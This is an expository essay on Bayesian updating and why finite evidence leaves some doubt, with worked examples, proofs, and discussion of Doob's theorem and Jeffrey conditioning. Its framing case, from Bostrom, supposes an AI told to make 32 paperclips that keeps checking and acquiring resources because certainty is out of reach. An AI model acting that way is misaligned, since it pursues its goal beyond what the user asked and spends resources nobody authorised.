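# Why finite evidence cannot make a Bayesian agent certain, and what this means for AI task completion

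## Degrees of belief and the question of when a task is done

A Bayesian agent is a person or machine that holds its beliefs as probabilities and revises them by a fixed rule when evidence comes in. Philosophers and statisticians use the idea as a model of good reasoning, and some writers on AI use it to think about how a very capable machine would behave, including when it would stop working on a task. In an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), someone tells an AI to make 32 paperclips. The AI runs its machinery, counts the clips in the tray and gets 32. It then has to decide whether to stop or check again, because the count could be wrong or a clip could be slightly out of specification.

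Even if the AI can never be certain that it has made 32 paperclips, we need a further argument to show that it will never stop checking. The AI's uncertainty follows mathematically, under conditions that can be stated exactly, from the rule by which it revises its beliefs. Whether it keeps checking also depends on what it is trying to bring about, how much time and effort another check takes, and what else it could do instead. People who are 99.9% sure that they locked the door, for example, usually walk away.

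### Credence, Bayes' theorem and conditionalization

A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. A credence of 1 is certainty that the claim is true, and a credence of 0 is certainty that it is false. Let H be the claim that the tray holds 32 paperclips and that all of them meet the specification. If the AI's credence in H is 0.9, its remaining doubt is its credence in not-H, which has to be 0.1 because the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1.

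The Dutch book argument is a traditional answer to why degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability. Suppose an AI has credence 0.9 in H and 0.2 in not-H, and will buy any bet at the price its credence makes fair. A bookmaker sells it a ticket for 90 cents that pays $1 if H is true, and a ticket for 20 cents that pays $1 if H is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the AI spends $1.10 to get $1.00 back whether or not H is true, and it could have worked out this loss beforehand.

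Bostrom does not think the argument gives machines much reason to make their credences coherent. An agent that does not expect to meet such a bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by having some incoherent credences and may save effort. This seems right, so results about Bayesian agents, which describe an idealised reasoner, apply to an actual AI system only to the extent that it approximates that ideal.

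The next notion is conditional probability. P(H | E), read "the probability of H given E", is the probability of H on the supposition that E is true. As long as P(E) is above 0, the definition is

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

The order of the two letters matters a great deal. Let E be the event that a camera over the tray reports "pass". Then P(E | H) is a fact about the camera, and an engineer can measure it by showing the camera a lot of good trays. P(H | E) is the quantity that the AI needs, and it depends partly on the camera and partly on how likely a good tray was in the first place. Bayes' theorem gets from one to the other:

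P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The proof takes one line. By the definition of conditional probability, P(H and E) equals P(E | H) × P(H), and it also equals P(H | E) × P(E). Set the two products equal and divide by P(E). To find P(E) itself, add up the two ways in which a "pass" can come about, with a good tray and with a bad one:

P(E) = P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not-H) × P(not-H)

The agent's credence in H before it sees the evidence, P(H), is its prior, and its credence afterwards is its posterior. The posterior from one observation serves as the prior for the next.

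Bayes' theorem on its own only relates credences that an agent holds at a single moment. It does not oblige anyone to change their mind. For that a Bayesian needs a further rule, conditionalization: on learning E and nothing more, the agent's new credence in H is its old credence in H given E. The words "and nothing more" do real work in the paperclip case. What the AI learns is that the camera reported "pass". It does not learn that there are 32 good paperclips. An agent that mistook the report for the fact would jump straight to credence 1 in H, and there would be no puzzle about when to stop. (The AI does become certain of something under this rule, namely that the report came in.)

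None of this determines the agent's first prior, the one it has before any evidence. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue for one systematic approach, Solomonoff induction. It combines the Bayesian framework with algorithmic information theory, the study of how short a program can be and still produce a given string of data. Roughly, explanations get a higher prior if a shorter program can express them. The paperclip example only requires that the AI start with some prior probability.

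### One check, worked by hand

Suppose that number is 0.9, perhaps because nine in ten earlier batches came out right. The camera reports "pass" with probability 0.99 if the count is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. It reports "pass". How strongly should the AI now believe that the count is right?

The quickest route goes through odds. The odds on H are the credence in H divided by the credence in not-H, so a credence of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1. To see what evidence does to odds, write out Bayes' theorem once for H and once for not-H, and divide the first line by the second. P(E) appears in both and cancels, which leaves

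posterior odds = prior odds × P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. For a "pass" from this camera, the ratio is 0.99 / 0.01, or 99, so the odds go from 9:1 to 891:1. These odds correspond to a credence of 891 / 892, or about 0.9989.

Counting trays gives the same answer. Out of 10,000 trays, 9,000 are right and 1,000 are wrong. The camera passes 8,910 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones, so one in every 892 trays that pass is wrong. A pass therefore lowers the AI's doubt from 1 in 10 to 1 in 892. Some doubt remains because the camera can pass a wrong tray, and the proof that doubt always remains will start from this fact.

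People often confuse the posterior with the camera's accuracy. The camera is right 99 times in 100, but if the AI had begun with a credence of only 0.01 that the count was right, its posterior after the same "pass" would have been 0.5. Its prior odds would have been 1 to 99, and the "pass" would have raised them to 1 to 1.

A "fail" has a likelihood ratio of 0.01 / 0.99, or 1/99, so it lowers the odds on H from 9:1 to 1:11 and the AI's credence in H from 0.9 to about 0.083. Before it looks, the AI expects a "pass" with probability 0.892 and a "fail" with probability 0.108. The average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by these probabilities, is exactly 0.9, the prior. The AI will probably be more confident after looking, but the small chance of a large drop in credence exactly balances the large chance of a small rise. The expected posterior equals the prior for every Bayesian agent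 and every observation.

### Expected utility

This makes it seem odd that the AI would check. Explaining why it might requires a model of what the AI is trying to achieve, and the usual model is the expected-utility maximiser. This agent assigns a number, called a utility, to every outcome. It calculates the expected utility of each available action by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, then adding the products. It chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

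Give the AI a goal worth 1 if it is achieved and 0 if it is not. If an action leads to success with probability p, its expected utility is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

With this kind of goal, expected utility equals the probability of success, so an agent that maximises one maximises the other. It prefers a probability of 0.9989 to 0.9, and 0.99999 to 0.9989. The calculation doesn't include the electricity or time the AI uses for checking unless the designer adds them.

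At its prior of 0.9, the AI can stop, which has an expected utility of 0.9. Or it can look through the camera once, stop on a "pass", and on a "fail" scrap the batch and make a new one, which again has a 0.9 chance of being right. The chance that the count is right and the camera passes it is 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.891. The chance of a "fail" followed by a correct new batch is 0.108 × 0.9, or 0.0972. If looking and remaking don't reduce utility, the second plan has an expected utility of 0.9882, so the maximiser looks.

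Looking raises the AI's expected utility only because the AI can act when the camera reports "fail". If it couldn't make new paperclips, looking would leave its expected utility at 0.9, the average of the two posteriors. Bostrom notes the standard principle in decision theory that information has no value to an agent if it will never affect the agent's decisions. This calculation covers only the first look, when there is still a 1 in 10 chance that something is wrong. By the thousandth look, there is almost nothing left to gain, and even a very small disutility from looking might make stopping the better choice.

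### Where the question came from

Bostrom's paper is about the motives of superintelligent machines, whose powers of reasoning far exceed any human's. He argues that agents with very different final goals (the things they pursue for their own sake) would have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, including acquiring resources. The 32 paperclips appear in a footnote addressing the objection that an agent with a small goal needs only a small amount of resources. Bostrom specifies that the AI maximises expected utility, that acquiring resources has no relevant cost to it, and that no other action has a higher expected utility. The footnote describes tests that make the AI "doubly sure", with benefits that shrink steeply from one test to the next, but does not mention certainty.

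A reader of the footnote introduced the idea of certainty in *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many people write about AI risk. The post quotes the footnote and infers that a machine could never halt after achieving its goal, because it could never be fully certain that it had achieved it. The post presents this inference as tempting but flawed, since programmers write terminating programs every day, and then turns to a puzzle about goals that require less than certainty.

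An early version of the post blamed the machine's uncertainty on the problem of induction, the philosophical question of what justifies reasoning from observed things to unobserved ones. A commenter objected that the real obstacle was that "finitely many bits of information" cannot move a Bayesian reasoner from a probability strictly between 0 and 1 to exactly 0 or 1, and that induction was beside the point.

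This is a better diagnosis. Even if someone solved the problem of induction, and everyone agreed that conditionalization is the right way to learn and that 0.9 was the right prior for the tray, the AI would still have a doubt of 1 in 892 after a "pass". The doubt arises within the method because the camera sometimes passes bad trays, so justifying the method would not reduce it. The post's author thought the distinction bordered on pedantry but changed the wording, and later cut the sentence.

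A further comment, that the problem extends to knowledge that is not inductive, prompted the cut. According to that comment, an AI asked to calculate pi to ten decimal places would also keep checking its answer, because deduction has limits too. This is not quite right for an ideal Bayesian agent. The probability rules give every mathematical truth a credence of 1, so it has no doubt about the digits of pi. But a physical computer can have a faulty memory chip, so whether it has stored the correct digits is a question about the hardware, much like the question about the tray.

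Other commenters under *A Little Puzzle about Termination* doubted that the AI would behave this way. One pointed out that a script for finding the prime factors of a number runs through its steps and ends, and checks its answer only if somebody has written a check into it. That is true of most software, which is why the paperclip case needs an expected-utility maximiser. In the calculation above, the AI looked through the camera without being instructed to, because looking had the higher expected utility (0.9882 against 0.9).

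Another commenter thought cameras were the wrong thing to worry about. After a few good pictures, the commenter argued, the AI would mainly be unsure whether these objects were what the user meant by paperclips, and any half-decent system would ask. Suppose that H includes the condition that the clips are the kind the user had in mind. A tray of 32 flawless clips of the wrong kind will get a "pass" about as often as a tray of the right kind, so the likelihood ratio between these two possibilities is close to 1, and the camera's report barely changes the AI's doubt about whether it made the right kind. Asking the user would reduce that doubt. The reply in the thread was that the AI would ask, but would do other things too. If it wanted the greatest possible confidence, it could always do something more to raise its confidence by an ever smaller amount.

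## Why finite evidence leaves some doubt

After one "pass" from the camera, the AI's doubt about the tray was 1 in 892. More passes would shrink the doubt further, but no finite number of them would bring it to zero. More generally, suppose an agent starts with a credence strictly between 0 and 1 in a hypothesis H, and updates by conditionalization on a finite series of observations. If each observation, given the ones before it, had a probability above 0 both if H is true and if H is false, then the agent's final credence in H is also strictly between 0 and 1.

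The result is false without the condition on the observations. The camera meets this condition because it can give either report for either kind of tray.

### Two proofs

One proof uses log-odds, the logarithm of the odds on H (here to base 2). The odds form of Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so

new log-odds = old log-odds + log₂(likelihood ratio)

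A credence of 0.5 means even odds, which is 0 on this scale. A credence of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, which is about 3.17. Each one-unit increase doubles the odds. The odds grow without limit as a credence approaches 1, so certainty has no finite value on the scale. A credence of 1 corresponds to plus infinity and a credence of 0 to minus infinity.

Each observation is possible whether the hypothesis is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is one positive number divided by another, and the logarithm of that ratio is finite. The agent starts with finite log-odds and adds finitely many of these logarithms, so the total is finite and the credence is neither 0 nor 1. A "pass" from the camera adds log₂ 99, or about 6.63, which raises the AI's log-odds from 3.17 to 9.80, but certainty would require infinite log-odds.

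The proof does not require independent observations. If the AI takes two photographs in the same bad light, the likelihood ratio for the second is its probability given H and the first photograph, divided by its probability given not-H and the first photograph. The sum still has finitely many finite terms.

The other proof does without logarithms. Let E be the agent's whole record of observations, however long, and assume that P(E) is above 0. Bayes' theorem with P(E) written out in full is

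P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not-H) × P(not-H)]

This fraction equals 1 only if the second term in the denominator is 0. The prior in H was below 1, so P(not-H) is above 0, and the term is 0 only if P(E | not-H) is 0. The credence therefore becomes 1 exactly when the record had no chance of arising if H were false. By the same reasoning, it becomes 0 exactly when P(E | H) is 0. So a conditionalizing agent can move from an intermediate credence to certainty only by observing something that has probability 0 under one of the two hypotheses.

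By the same formula, an agent that starts out certain stays certain. If P(not-H) is 0, the second term disappears and the fraction is 1 for any E the agent thought possible, and if P(H) is 0, the fraction is 0. On the log-odds scale, infinity plus any finite number is still infinity. If the AI were certain before looking that the tray was right, it would still be certain after a thousand "fails" in a row, and would have to attribute them to an extraordinarily unlikely run of camera errors. This is the reason for Cromwell's rule, the statistician Dennis Lindley's advice to avoid priors of 0 and 1 except where logic requires them.

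### Bits of data and bits of evidence

A bit of evidence is one unit of base-2 log-odds, which is different from the bit used to measure data storage. The LessWrong commenter's phrase "finitely many bits of information" could suggest that the AI needs more data.

A report of "pass" or "fail" is one bit of data, but a "pass" from this camera carries 6.63 bits of evidence. If another camera passed good trays just as often but let through only one bad tray in a million, its report would still be one bit of data, but a "pass" would carry log₂ 990,000, or about 19.9 bits of evidence. A photograph of the workshop ceiling might fill ten million bits of storage and carry no evidence, since it would look the same whether the tray was right or wrong. A single "pass" would be enough to make the AI certain if the camera never passed a bad tray, so the AI's doubt does not come from a shortage of data.

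So the agent can't become certain because the likelihood ratio stays finite as long as a bad tray has some chance of getting a "pass". The proofs take the prior and the camera's error rates as given, so solving the problem of induction would not remove the doubt. An AI could also become certain without solving that problem. If it were convinced, for no good reason, that its camera never passes a bad tray, it would be certain after one "pass".

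### Checking again with the same camera

If the camera's errors are independent, meaning that a wrong report on one look doesn't change the chance of a wrong report on the next, every pass adds another 6.63 bits. Three passes reduce the AI's doubt to about 1 in 8.7 million. Ten reduce it to about 1 in 8 × 10²⁰, which is much smaller than any engineer would claim for a real inspection.

The trouble is that the AI is looking through one camera. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the camera is stuck, so that it reports "pass" every time regardless of what is in front of it. Otherwise it works as before. A bad tray can now get n passes in a row in two ways: a working camera errs n times, or the camera is stuck. The likelihood ratio for n straight passes is

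[0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.99ⁿ] / [0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.01ⁿ]

| Passes in a row | Likelihood ratio, independent errors | AI's doubt | Likelihood ratio, camera may be stuck | AI's doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1 in 892 | 98 | 1 in 883 |
| 2 | 9,801 | 1 in 88,000 | 4,901 | 1 in 44,000 |
| 3 | 970,299 | 1 in 8.7 million | 9,607 | 1 in 86,000 |
| 4 | 96 million | 1 in 865 million | 9,605 | 1 in 86,000 |
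| 10 | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 1 in 8 × 10²⁰ | 9,044 | 1 in 81,000 |
| 100 | 4 × 10¹⁹⁹ | 1 in 3 × 10²⁰⁰ | 3,661 | 1 in 33,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 × 10¹⁹⁹⁵ | 1 in 4 × 10¹⁹⁹⁶ | 1.4 | 1 in 14 |

The first look provides almost as much evidence as before. The evidence peaks by the third look, and each further "pass" makes the AI slightly less confident that the tray is good. The bottom of the fraction can't go below 0.0001, so the ratio can't go above 10,000 however many passes there are. The top keeps falling, because a working camera fails a good tray one time in a hundred and would almost certainly have reported a "fail" at least once in a thousand looks. After a thousand passes, the AI thinks it about 72% likely that the camera is stuck. Its credence that the tray is good has fallen to about 0.93, close to what it was before the first look.

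The theorem shows only that the doubt cannot be exactly zero. The shared fault matters much more in practice because it keeps the doubt above roughly 1 in 90,000 as long as the camera reports only passes.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, modelled the same effect in police line-ups. They assumed that half of all suspects are guilty. They estimated from experiments on eyewitnesses that a witness at a fair line-up picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. At a biased line-up, where the suspect stands out or an officer drops hints, they assumed that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If only 1 line-up in 10,000 is biased, the probability of guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. If 1 in 100 is biased, the probability of guilt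 never reaches 95%, however many witnesses unanimously pick the suspect.

These figures depend on the assumption that a bias affects every witness or none. Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the police might run the procedure properly for some witnesses and badly for others, which would weaken the effect. But they also suspect that real line-ups go wrong more often than 1 time in 100, which would strengthen it.

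They also found a precedent in the Talmud, which records a rule that the Sanhedrin, which had 23 judges for ordinary capital cases, acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to condemn him. In the line-up model, a suspect whom all 23 witnesses identify is only slightly more likely to be guilty than innocent.

A single "fail" can strengthen the evidence for success by showing that the camera is not stuck. Suppose the AI gets nine passes and one "fail" in ten looks. A stuck camera could not have reported the "fail", so the camera works and the nine passes count in full. The likelihood ratio is 99⁸, or about 9 × 10¹⁵, compared with 9,044 for ten passes out of ten. The AI could get most of this benefit by deliberately showing the camera an empty tray and seeing whether it reports "fail". Weighing the paperclips would also help, because a stuck camera would not affect the scales.

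For tasks that look purely mathematical, the shared fault is usually in the computer. Gunn and colleagues consider the Rabin–Miller test, which cryptographers use to check whether a large number is prime. Each round of the test rejects a composite (non-prime) number with probability at least 3/4, so the chance that a composite number survives k rounds is at most 4⁻ᵏ. After 64 rounds that is 2⁻¹²⁸, a level that cryptographers treat as safe. But a stray cosmic ray can flip a bit in the computer's memory. In one short program that the paper examines, the instruction that returns "prime" and the instruction that returns "not prime" differ by a single bit, so one flip could make the program accept every odd number it tests. If p is the probability of such a flip, the chance of accepting a composite number is

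4⁻ᵏ × (1 − p) + p

which is never below p. For code that has sat in ordinary memory for a month they put p at about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³, more than 2⁸⁰ times the target. From about the twenty-first round onwards, further rounds hardly reduce the risk. Memory that detects and corrects its own errors lowers the floor a great deal, and is a better investment than a hundred more rounds.

### What an agent can expect of its own future credence

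The rule that the expected posterior equals the prior has a short proof. An observation E will either happen or not, so the expected future credence in H is

P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not-E) × P(H | not-E) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E) = P(H)

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale, which *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (Huttegger, 2022) describes as "constant on average". So an agent can't foresee becoming more confident. If the AI were sure that tomorrow's inspection would leave it with a credence of 0.99, its credence would already have to be 0.99. If its credence is 0.9, it can assign a probability of at most 0.9 to ever becoming certain that the tray is right, since otherwise its expected future credence would be above 0.9.

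This property has an odd consequence for the camera that may be stuck. After three passes, a fourth "pass" slightly lowers the AI's credence in the tray. The AI's expected credence after the fourth check must equal its credence before it, so a "fail" must raise it. Three passes and a "fail" have a likelihood ratio of 99², or 9,801, compared with 9,607 for the three passes alone. The "fail" is evidence against the tray, but it also shows that the camera works, which makes the earlier passes stronger evidence for the tray. Here the second effect is slightly larger.

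### If the evidence never ended

Both proofs assume a finite record. They don't extend to an endless one, because an infinite sum of finite numbers can be infinite. If a camera errs independently on each look and cannot get stuck, each look at a good tray adds 6.63 bits to the log-odds 99% of the time and subtracts 6.63 bits 1% of the time, for an average gain of about 6.5 bits. Over an endless series of looks, the log-odds eventually exceed any finite level. The AI's credence therefore approaches 1, though it remains below 1 after any given look.

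A theorem that the mathematician Joseph Doob published in 1953 generalises this. Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2021) set out its conditions in *Deceptive Credences*. The agent updates by conditionalization, and H is a claim whose truth the entire endless record of observations would settle. The agent's credences are also countably additive, which means that if a claim divides into an endless list of mutually exclusive cases, its probability is the sum of theirs. Under these conditions, with probability 1, the agent's credence in H converges to 1 if H is true and to 0 if H is false. This is consistent with the martingale property. An AI with a credence of 0.9 in H gives a probability of 0.9 to its credence converging to 1 and a probability of 0.1 to its credence converging to 0, so the probability-weighted average of the two limits is 0.9.

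The camera that may be stuck does not satisfy the condition on H. A stuck camera would produce endless passes whether the tray was good or bad, so in that case even an infinite record leaves the AI at its prior of 0.9. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, gives a simple example of the same problem. Someone hears the results of endless tosses of a coin and has to work out which way it is biased and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses will reveal the bias but give no information about the denomination. Statisticians call this nonidentifiability. It disappears if the faulty readings depend even slightly on the truth. Gunn and colleagues point out that confidence would then fall as the fault became apparent, and later rise again towards 1 as the agent gathered enough of the weaker evidence.

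Philosophers disagree about how reassuring Doob's theorem is, even where its conditions hold, because "with probability 1" means according to the agent's own prior. An agent that satisfies the conditions has to be certain that it will converge to the truth, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

Belot thinks this certainty is a defect, and "orgulity" in his title is an old word for pride. He imagines an agent that sees an endless string of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether the string is periodic. Any finite run of digits is consistent with either answer. Suppose the agent is open-minded, meaning that whatever it has seen so far, some further digits would bring its credence that the string is periodic to at least one half, and others would bring it below one half. Then we can build a string that keeps the agent from ever settling on an answer by alternating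 between digits that raise its credence to at least one half and digits that lower it below one half. Belot proves that strings with this effect are typical in a topological sense, which depends on which strings lie close to one another and not on anyone's probabilities. Yet the agent has to give the set of all such strings a probability of 0.

In one of several replies, *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018) object to the topological standard. That standard treats the strings in which the share of 1s settles to one half as negligible, so anyone who believes that a coin is fair counts as immodest. An agent that gave probability 0 to every topologically negligible set would have to be certain that the share of 1s will swing forever between values near 0 and values near 1. This seems to me too strong a demand on any inquirer, and it counts against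 using topology to measure modesty. It doesn't answer Belot's simpler complaint that the agent must rule out its own failure even though anyone who knows its prior can describe a string on which it fails. *Pride and Probability*, a later paper on the same question, reaches mixed results on the topology. It identifies several classes of problem in which convergence to the truth is typical, but shows that every sufficiently complex class includes problems in which it is not.

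Elga (2015) replies in *Bayesian humility* that Belot's argument has no force against Bayesians who reject countable additivity. Without that requirement, an agent may give a positive probability to its own failure to converge. Gong and colleagues object that this kind of humility can fail to affect anything the agent does. In Elga's own example, the agent gives probability 1 to its credence converging to certainty in the wrong answer, but it can't tell that certainty from the correct kind and makes the same decisions in either case. The objection seems right, at least for an agent whose decisions depend only on its current credence in H.

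Huttegger keeps countable additivity, and in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015) he argues that most of the worry goes away when the theorem is put in the context of learning from a very large but finite number of observations. His 2022 paper adds infinitely small and infinitely large numbers to the standard theory. In that setting, convergence fails with a positive probability that is not infinitely small for hypotheses that finite evidence cannot approximate.

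Little of this affects the tray, because Belot's difficult cases are claims about the endless tail of a sequence, and "there are 32 good paperclips here" is not. Doob's theorem is of limited use to the AI because the AI will never have seen an infinite number of reports. If the tray is right and the camera's errors are independent, the AI's credence can still pass any level below 1 set in advance. Three passes in a row are enough for 0.999999.

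### Rounding in computers

The proofs apply to an agent that stores its credences exactly. Many programs store a probability as a double-precision floating-point number, which has 53 significant binary digits. Just below 1, the numbers this format can represent are about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, and the computer rounds to the nearest representable number. It therefore stores any credence within about 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ of 1 as exactly 1.

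With independent errors, the AI reaches that point quickly. Seven passes leave a doubt of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵, which the format can still represent approximately. The eighth pass reduces the doubt to about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁷, and the computer stores a credence of 1. From then on, P(not-H) is 0 in the formula, and no report from the camera can change the result. If eight "fails" followed those eight passes, an exact reasoner would return to 0.9, because the two runs cancel, but the program would stay at 1.

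A programmer can avoid this by storing the log-odds (about 56.2 after eight passes), which a computer can represent easily. Storing the doubt instead of the credence also works, because floating-point numbers are much closer together near 0 than near 1.

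## When evidence does produce certainty

A program that rounds its credence up to 1 becomes certain by accident. Conditionalization also produces certainty by design, every time the agent learns something. Put E in the place of H in the definition of conditional probability, and the result is

P(E | E) = P(E and E) / P(E) = 1

Before the AI looked at the tray, it gave a probability of 0.892 to the claim that the camera would report "pass". When the camera reported "pass", that probability rose to 1, and its log-odds went from about 3.05 to infinity in one step. This is consistent with the theorem about finite evidence, which covers only claims that leave each observation possible whether they are true or false. The claim about the camera falls outside the theorem because the AI can't observe a "pass" if the camera didn't report one.

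The agent also becomes certain of E's logical consequences. If E entails F, then "E and F" is the same event as E, so P(F | E) is 1. If E contradicts G, the two can't occur together, so P(G | E) is 0. The AI is therefore certain that the camera reported something and that it did not report "fail".

An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* divides each update into two stages. First, the agent's credence in E jumps to 1 without any inference. The agent then infers its new credences in everything else. The theorem limits only the inference, so it doesn't rule out the certainty that comes from the jump.

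### A coin that may have two heads

Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and an observer gives each possibility a credence of 0.5. A two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair coin lands heads half the time, so each head doubles the odds that the coin is two-headed. After 20 heads in a row, those odds are 1,048,576 to 1. Some doubt remains, because a fair coin can also land heads 20 times in a row. But a two-headed coin can't land tails, so a single tail reduces the credence that the coin is two-headed to 0, and no later run of heads can raise it.

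This refutation works only if the observer conditionalizes on "the coin landed tails". Suppose she allows that she misreads one toss in 1,000, independently each time, and conditionalizes on "it looked like tails". After 20 apparent heads, the odds that the coin has two heads are about 1.03 million to 1. An apparent tail now has a probability of 0.001 if the coin has two heads and 0.5 if it is fair, so it divides the odds by 500, to about 2,056 to 1. She should conclude that she probably misread the coin. A second apparent tail lowers the odds to about 4 to 1, and a third to about 1 to 122. Three apparent tails are strong evidence that the coin is fair, but not proof.

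### The conflict with regularity

Regularity is the requirement that every possible claim have a credence above 0. An agent can meet this requirement at the start, but not after it conditionalizes on evidence. When the AI learns that the camera reported "pass", its credence that the camera reported "fail" drops to 0, although a "fail" was possible. The current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* lists this conflict as an objection to regularity.

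The philosopher David Lewis avoided the conflict by applying regularity only to the credences an agent has before any evidence. Hájek, in his lecture slides *Staying Regular?*, calls agents at this stage "Bayesian Superbabies". This restriction makes the two principles consistent, but regularity then no longer applies once the agent has begun to learn. Hájek also points out that conditionalization requires some form of regularity. If E happens and its probability was 0, the formula divides by 0 and gives no answer. Conditionalization therefore depends on the agent keeping possibilities open, even though each update assigns some of them probability 0.

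Certainty would matter less if the agent could later revise it. Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesian defeat of certainties*, gives the example of a scientist who conditionalizes on the outcome of an experiment and later learns that her assistant misreported it. Her credence in the reported outcome is 1, and no evidence to which she gave a positive probability can lower it. *Bayesian Account of Diachronic Coherence and Dogmatic Attitudes* (2020), an article in an undergraduate philosophy journal, argues that the fault is in the updating rule and that the credence of 1 is acceptable. On this view, an agent may give fallible evidence a probability of 1 as long as it can lower that probability later. That leaves two ways to repair the theory: never give the evidence a credence of 1, or find an updating rule that can lower that credence.

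### Jeffrey conditioning

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey took the first way. *Fine-Grained Evidence* (Yablo, 2026) retells his best-known example, in which someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. The cloth looks green, but it might be blue or, very improbably, violet. Looking at it changes the observer's credence in each colour without making any of them certain. We can see how this affects another claim by adding invented figures for how likely cloth of each colour is to fade in the sun.

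| Colour | Credence before the look | Credence after the look | Credence that the cloth will fade, given the colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Blue | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Violet | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Jeffrey's rule applies to a partition, a list of possibilities E₁, E₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true. The new credence in H is an average of the old conditional credences, weighted by the new credences in the possibilities:

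new P(H) = old P(H | E₁) × new P(E₁) + old P(H | E₂) × new P(E₂) + …

Before the look, the credence that the cloth would fade was 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.43. After the look, it was 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.69.

The probability rules require the new credence in H to be the average of the new conditional credences, weighted by the new credences in the colours. Jeffrey's rule follows if we also assume that the conditional credences stay the same, which philosophers call rigidity. The candle changes the observer's opinion about which colour the cloth is, but not her opinion about how fast green cloth fades. Ordinary conditionalization is the special case in which one possibility gets a new credence of 1. If the observer became certain that the cloth was green, her credence that it will fade would be 0.80.

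The rule produces no new certainty as long as every colour that had some credence before the look still has some afterwards. If H had a credence strictly between 0 and 1, then H had positive credence given at least one of these colours, and not-H had positive credence given at least one. Those colours still have positive weight in the average, so neither H nor not-H can fall to 0. If a brighter candle lowered the credence in violet to exactly 0, the observer would become certain that the cloth was not violet. Jeffrey's rule could not undo that certainty either, as the article on dogmatic attitudes points out.

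Rescorla, in *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization*, shows that Jeffrey's rule can be needed even when the agent becomes certain of something. Suppose a person gives a credence of 1/4 to a vase being blue, 1/4 to its being green and 1/2 to its being neither. In dim light she becomes certain that it is blue or green, and 99% confident that it is green. If she conditionalizes on "blue or green", her credence that the vase is green and that a fair coin tossed in another room landed heads will be 1/4, which would require her to think blue and green equally likely. Jeffrey's rule gives 99/200, which is clearly better. Rescorla concludes that conditionalization on E applies only when the new credence in E accounts for the whole change in the agent's other credences. In this example, her credence also shifted from blue to green.

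### Where the new credences come from

Jeffrey's rule takes the figures 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 as inputs, without explaining where they come from. Jeffrey thought that no sentence could capture the exact quality of what the observer saw, so one could only describe its effect on her credences. Yablo reports the usual complaint that this makes observation a black box that outputs probabilities. A careful look and a blow to the head could produce the same three numbers, and the rule would apply in the same way to both.

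Jeffrey's rule also gives no guidance about repeated looks. The first look multiplied the relative weights of green, blue and violet by factors in the ratio 56 : 20 : 3. If a second look by the same candle had the same effect, the credence in green would rise to 0.88, and a third look would take it to 0.96. The observer could become almost sure of the colour by staring at the cloth, even if she learned nothing new after the first look. The earlier discussion of repeated photographs dealt with this problem by using the probability of the second photograph given the first. Jeffrey's rule can't use such a probability, because it has no sentence that describes what the observer saw.

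*Superconditioning* (2024) connects the two rules by representing shifts like the one by candlelight as ordinary conditionalization in a more detailed set of possibilities. In the cloth example, let X be a claim with a probability of 0.56 if the cloth is green, 0.20 if it is blue and 0.03 if it is violet. Conditionalizing on X changes the credences in these colours from 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 to 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. If X bears on fading only through the colour, the credence that the cloth will fade is 0.69, as before. The paper treats claims like X as formal idealisations, which the agent need not be able to consider.

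A person may be unable to put X into words, but a machine with a digital camera often can. X could be the claim that the sensor recorded this exact grid of pixel values. Jeffrey's reason for giving up conditionalization is therefore weaker for the paperclip AI than for someone looking at an object by candlelight. The difficulty for the AI is finding the likelihoods, since it needs to know how probable that exact image would be for each possible state of the tray.

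### Whether anything has to be certain

Jeffrey was arguing against an older view, held by the American philosopher C. I. Lewis, that nothing can be probable unless something is certain. Lewis reasoned that the cloth is probably green only in relation to some evidence, and that if this evidence is itself only probable, it needs further evidence, and so on without end. He stopped the regress at experience, holding that the observer can't be wrong that the cloth looks green to her, even if she is wrong that it is green.

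Jeffrey replied that the regress never starts. Looking at the cloth causes the observer's credence of 0.70 without any inference, and her other credences then adjust. Rescorla adds a difficulty for Lewis's choice of foundation. Scientists base their conclusions on instrument readings, fossil sites and rates of illness, and hardly ever on how things look to them. It is also not obvious that people are infallible about their own experience. Lewis may be right that a chain of inferences has to begin somewhere, but that doesn't show that it has to begin with a credence of 1.

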